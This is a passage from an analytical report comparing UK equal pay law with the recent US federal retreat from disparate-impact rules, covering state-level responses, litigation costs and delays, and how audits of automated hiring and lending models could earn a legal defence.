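Abolishing the liability would also remove the fear of testing. A new federal credit rule still allows American lenders to monitor their results by group, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. But a lender that finds an unintended gap now has less reason to act on it.

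### Whether judges can assess models

Deciding whether a model is proportionate can involve difficult technical questions, and most judges have no training in statistics or machine learning. Opponents expect judges to make mistakes that would leave companies unable to predict what the law requires.

The equal pay cases give this objection some support. Appeal judges found errors in the original tribunals' reasoning in *Walker*, *Edgar*, *Perkins* and *Next*. These were hard cases that somebody thought worth appealing, so tribunals go wrong less often than this list suggests. The errors concerned what counts as a cause, whether a claimant must share the reason for her group's disadvantage, and which group's pay needs justifying. These questions have little to do with technical evidence, so a judge trained in machine learning could have made the same errors.

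Putting the burden of proof on the company makes the court's technical task easier, because the court has to decide whether the company has proved its explanation rather than work out how the model functions. Tribunals can also appoint an independent expert, as they already do in equal value cases, although this adds to the delay.

### The federal retreat in the United States

The executive order directed federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, review their pending cases and begin repealing regulations, but it could not repeal any statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice and Energy departments withdrew their guidance in 2025, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

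The Justice Department then finalised a rule in December 2025 that removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported. The Education Department followed on 23 July with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment.

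The change to credit rules matters most for automated decisions. Since 1977 the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" for neutral lending practices that harm a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change. Lenders remain liable if they deliberately use a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or sex.

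| Field | Federal change | Status | Who can still bring a claim about effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Agencies have largely stopped pursuing these cases | The order has applied since April 2025, but Title VII is unchanged | Workers and applicants |
| Credit | The CFPB removed the effects test | In force since 21 July 2026; two lawsuits challenge it | Borrowers, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the statute |
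| Housing | HUD proposed repealing its 2013 rule on discriminatory effects | Proposed in January 2026 and not yet final in August | Tenants, buyers and mortgage applicants |
| Federally funded programmes | Justice and Education repealed their rules; HUD proposed to do the same | Justice and Education final; HUD not yet final in August 2026 | Nobody privately under Title VI, since only agencies could enforce the effects rules |

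The government's legal argument is strongest in the last row, where HUD relies on *Alexander v. Sandoval*, the 2001 US Supreme Court decision that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The argument is much weaker for employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. It is also weak for housing, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims there in 2015, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* explains.

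It is disputed whether US credit law allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB says the best reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), written by industry lawyers, welcomes a return to the statute's text and to stricter standards of evidence. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether judges will agree with the CFPB.

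Fair housing groups sued the Bureau in May 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought on 29 October. Their lawyers point out that lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. This comparison is a better answer than raw refusal rates to the objection that the groups differ, although other financial differences could account for some of the remaining gap.

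HUD says it only wants to leave the interpretation of the Fair Housing Act to the courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance disputes this, noting that HUD had already announced it would not enforce the Act in disparate-impact cases (NFHA, 2026). On the broader charge of racial balancing, Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights told the Associated Press that the disparate-impact standard is meant to stop an "unjust and unnecessary barrier". An employer or school that can show its rule is necessary does not have to change it.

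### What state law still requires

States can keep their own rules, and in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in employment and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

New Jersey's rule of December 2025 covers employment, housing and home lending, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block the rule. Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, quotes the association's lawyers as calling it "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation".

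*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes two detailed complaints by the association. The first is that the rule requires businesses in housing and home lending to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. This requirement is close to the British position and reasonable for a lender that can test its own model. The second is that claimants can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. If the association has read the rule correctly, the second complaint is much stronger, because a lender could have to defend a gap that its own decisions did not produce.

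The association says the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law. No judge had ruled when Romero's report appeared on 4 September. The executive order also told the US attorney general to look for ways federal law might override such state rules.

The federal agencies' retreat has mattered most where only the government could enforce the law. Job applicants can still sue employers or Workday, whatever the agencies do. Section 69 likewise gives individual workers the right to sue, so a hostile government would need Parliament to repeal or amend the section. The disadvantage is that workers have to bring the cases themselves.

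### The length and cost of equal pay claims

Equal pay claims can take many years, even after the burden has moved to the employer.

| Claim | Start | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Enderby | 1986 | The European Court of Justice ruled on the legal questions in 1993 |
| Asda | 2014 | In early 2025 a tribunal found most of the sample shop jobs equal in value to warehouse jobs, leaving Asda's defence for a later hearing |
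| Next | 2018 | The claimants won in 2024; after a mixed appeal ruling in September 2026, both sides want to appeal further |
| Tesco | 2018 | The first equal value hearing is due in 2027 |

Leigh Day notes that Next did not challenge the finding that the shop and warehouse jobs were of equal value, so at least that point is settled. Tesco's case returned to the Employment Appeal Tribunal in February 2026 (*Tesco Stores Ltd v Ms K Element & Others*, 2026). The three retailers together face more than 110,000 claimants.

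Equal pay bills can be very large. In September 2023 Birmingham City Council halted all non-essential spending, partly because it estimated that it owed up to £760 million in equal pay, a figure critics later disputed. Most of such a bill is back pay, which the council would already have spent if it had paid women equally. The legal process adds fees for lawyers and experts, and years of uncertainty.

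The sum each claimant can recover is often small. A Next shop worker on 20 hours a week lost about £957 a year because of the £0.92 difference in hourly basic pay. Over six years, the usual limit on back pay in England and Wales, that comes to roughly £5,700. Few people could pay for an expert and a legal team from that, which is why thousands of workers bring their claims together.

A rejected job applicant may have even less at stake. In the running example, the 800 rejected women each lost an average of one sixteenth of an interview to the unexplained part of the gap. If one interview in five leads to a job, and the job is worth £8,000 more to her than the alternative, each woman's average loss is £100. All 800 claims together would be worth £80,000, less than a thorough expert investigation might cost. Compensation for injury to feelings, available in discrimination but not equal pay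 claims, would raise the total. Even so, a shifted burden would do little for applicants without the support of a union, regulator or group claim.

Tribunal delays make this worse. The Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2026) reported in March that tribunals were listing many discrimination hearings as far ahead as 2028, and that the wait harms the most vulnerable claimants most. By the hearing, a company may have replaced its model several times, so a claimant would need an early order to preserve the version used to reject her.

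Tribunal judgments are a poor guide to how often claimants succeed, because most equal pay claims end in settlement or withdrawal. A settlement may reflect a strong claim or an employer's wish to avoid ten years of litigation, and the terms are usually confidential.

### Whether the law narrowed the pay gap

The clearest improvement in women's relative pay came before anyone could bring a claim under the Equal Pay Act. Parliament passed the Act in 1970 but gave employers until the end of 1975 to comply. In those five years, employers and unions removed separate, lower rates for women from their pay agreements, and the average hourly pay of women in full-time work rose from about 63% of men's to about 72%. It reached about 75% in 1977.

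The Act probably deserves much of the credit, although government limits on pay rises in the mid-1970s also favoured low-paid workers. The timing suggests that a clear prohibition with a deadline did more than later litigation over complicated reasons for unequal pay. A ban on using sex as an input to a model would be similarly easy to follow, but disputes about career breaks or market rates would remain.

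Later progress was slower. Downie puts the median pay gap for full-time workers in the UK at 9.4% in 2016 and 9.1% in 2017. Downie also notes that the European Commission had acknowledged that existing laws had done little to close the gap in Europe. But the gap also reflects who holds the senior jobs, so its persistence does not prove that the Act failed.

### Extending equal pay to race and disability

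A Black worker who earns less than a white colleague for equal work cannot use section 69 and must rely on general discrimination law. Downie argues that this gives other groups weaker protection than women, even though some of their pay gaps are larger. Research from 2017 found that Bangladeshi men born in the UK earned 26% less than white men, and Bangladeshi immigrant men earned 48% less.

The general law has one advantage, which is that claimants can compare themselves with a hypothetical colleague. A woman challenging her pay who has no real comparator can do this only if she alleges direct discrimination. But the hypothetical colleague's circumstances must not be materially different from the claimant's. Downie observes that differences in skills, qualifications or responsibilities can therefore defeat the comparison, whereas under section 69 the employer would have to prove that better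 qualifications explain the higher pay.

In July 2024, the UK government promised a draft Equality (Race and Disability) Bill that would extend the right to equal pay to ethnic minorities and disabled people. In April 2025, it called for evidence on how to do this, on stopping employers from using outsourcing to avoid equal pay, and on a new enforcement unit. The proposal has not changed the Equality Act.

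Race would make the choice of comparator harder. The 2017 research found no pay gap between white men and Chinese or Indian men, so an average for all Asian workers would hide how Bangladeshi men's pay compares. HUD objects to disparate-impact law partly because it considers such categories arbitrary. Comparing two individuals avoids averages, but the law would still have to say whether, for example, a Bangladeshi worker could choose an Indian colleague as his comparator, or a worker with one disability could choose a colleague with another.

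Extending section 69 would be useful for software that recommends salaries, a growing area, but it would not help people whom software rejects for a job or a loan.

### Litigation and audits compared

Unlike litigation, an audit before deployment can find a disparity before the system harms anyone, and it does not require anyone to suspect discrimination or risk money on a claim. But it tests the system under expected conditions, and live cases may differ, as they did in Amsterdam.

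| Approach | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or group claims | The effect of the real system on real applicants, including the threshold and what recruiters did with the scores | Disparities nobody knows about, and losses too small to be worth a claim |
| Audit before deployment | Changes in result when only a name changes, and large gaps in the test data | Changes in the applicants, the settings or the way staff use the system |
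| Audit that earns a legal defence | The same faults, with a stronger reason for companies to look for them | The same changes, as well as individual cases that the company cannot explain |

A legal defence would also give companies a reason to commission small audits, which are less likely to detect a disparity. Suppose a model's selection rates for men and women truly differ by four percentage points, and an auditor passes it unless the measured gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and an overall selection rate of 25%, the model would pass about 46% of the time. With 200 of each, it would pass about 85% of the time. The law would have to set a minimum sample size and require the auditor to rule out a gap above a stated size, not just fail to find one.

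Equal pay law already contains an audit of this kind. Under section 131 of the Equality Act, if a job evaluation study has given a woman's job a lower value than a man's, the tribunal must find that the two jobs are not of equal value unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the study was discriminatory or otherwise unreliable. An employer can therefore protect itself by evaluating its jobs properly, but it can lose that protection if a claimant exposes a flaw in the study.

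This protection covers only the question that the study examined, so an employer must still explain a difference in pay between jobs with the same score. The TUC's audit defence is broader, because an employer could use it to avoid explaining a particular decision. Under the narrower model, a sound name-swap test would help a company answer a claim of direct discrimination, but not a claim about career breaks.
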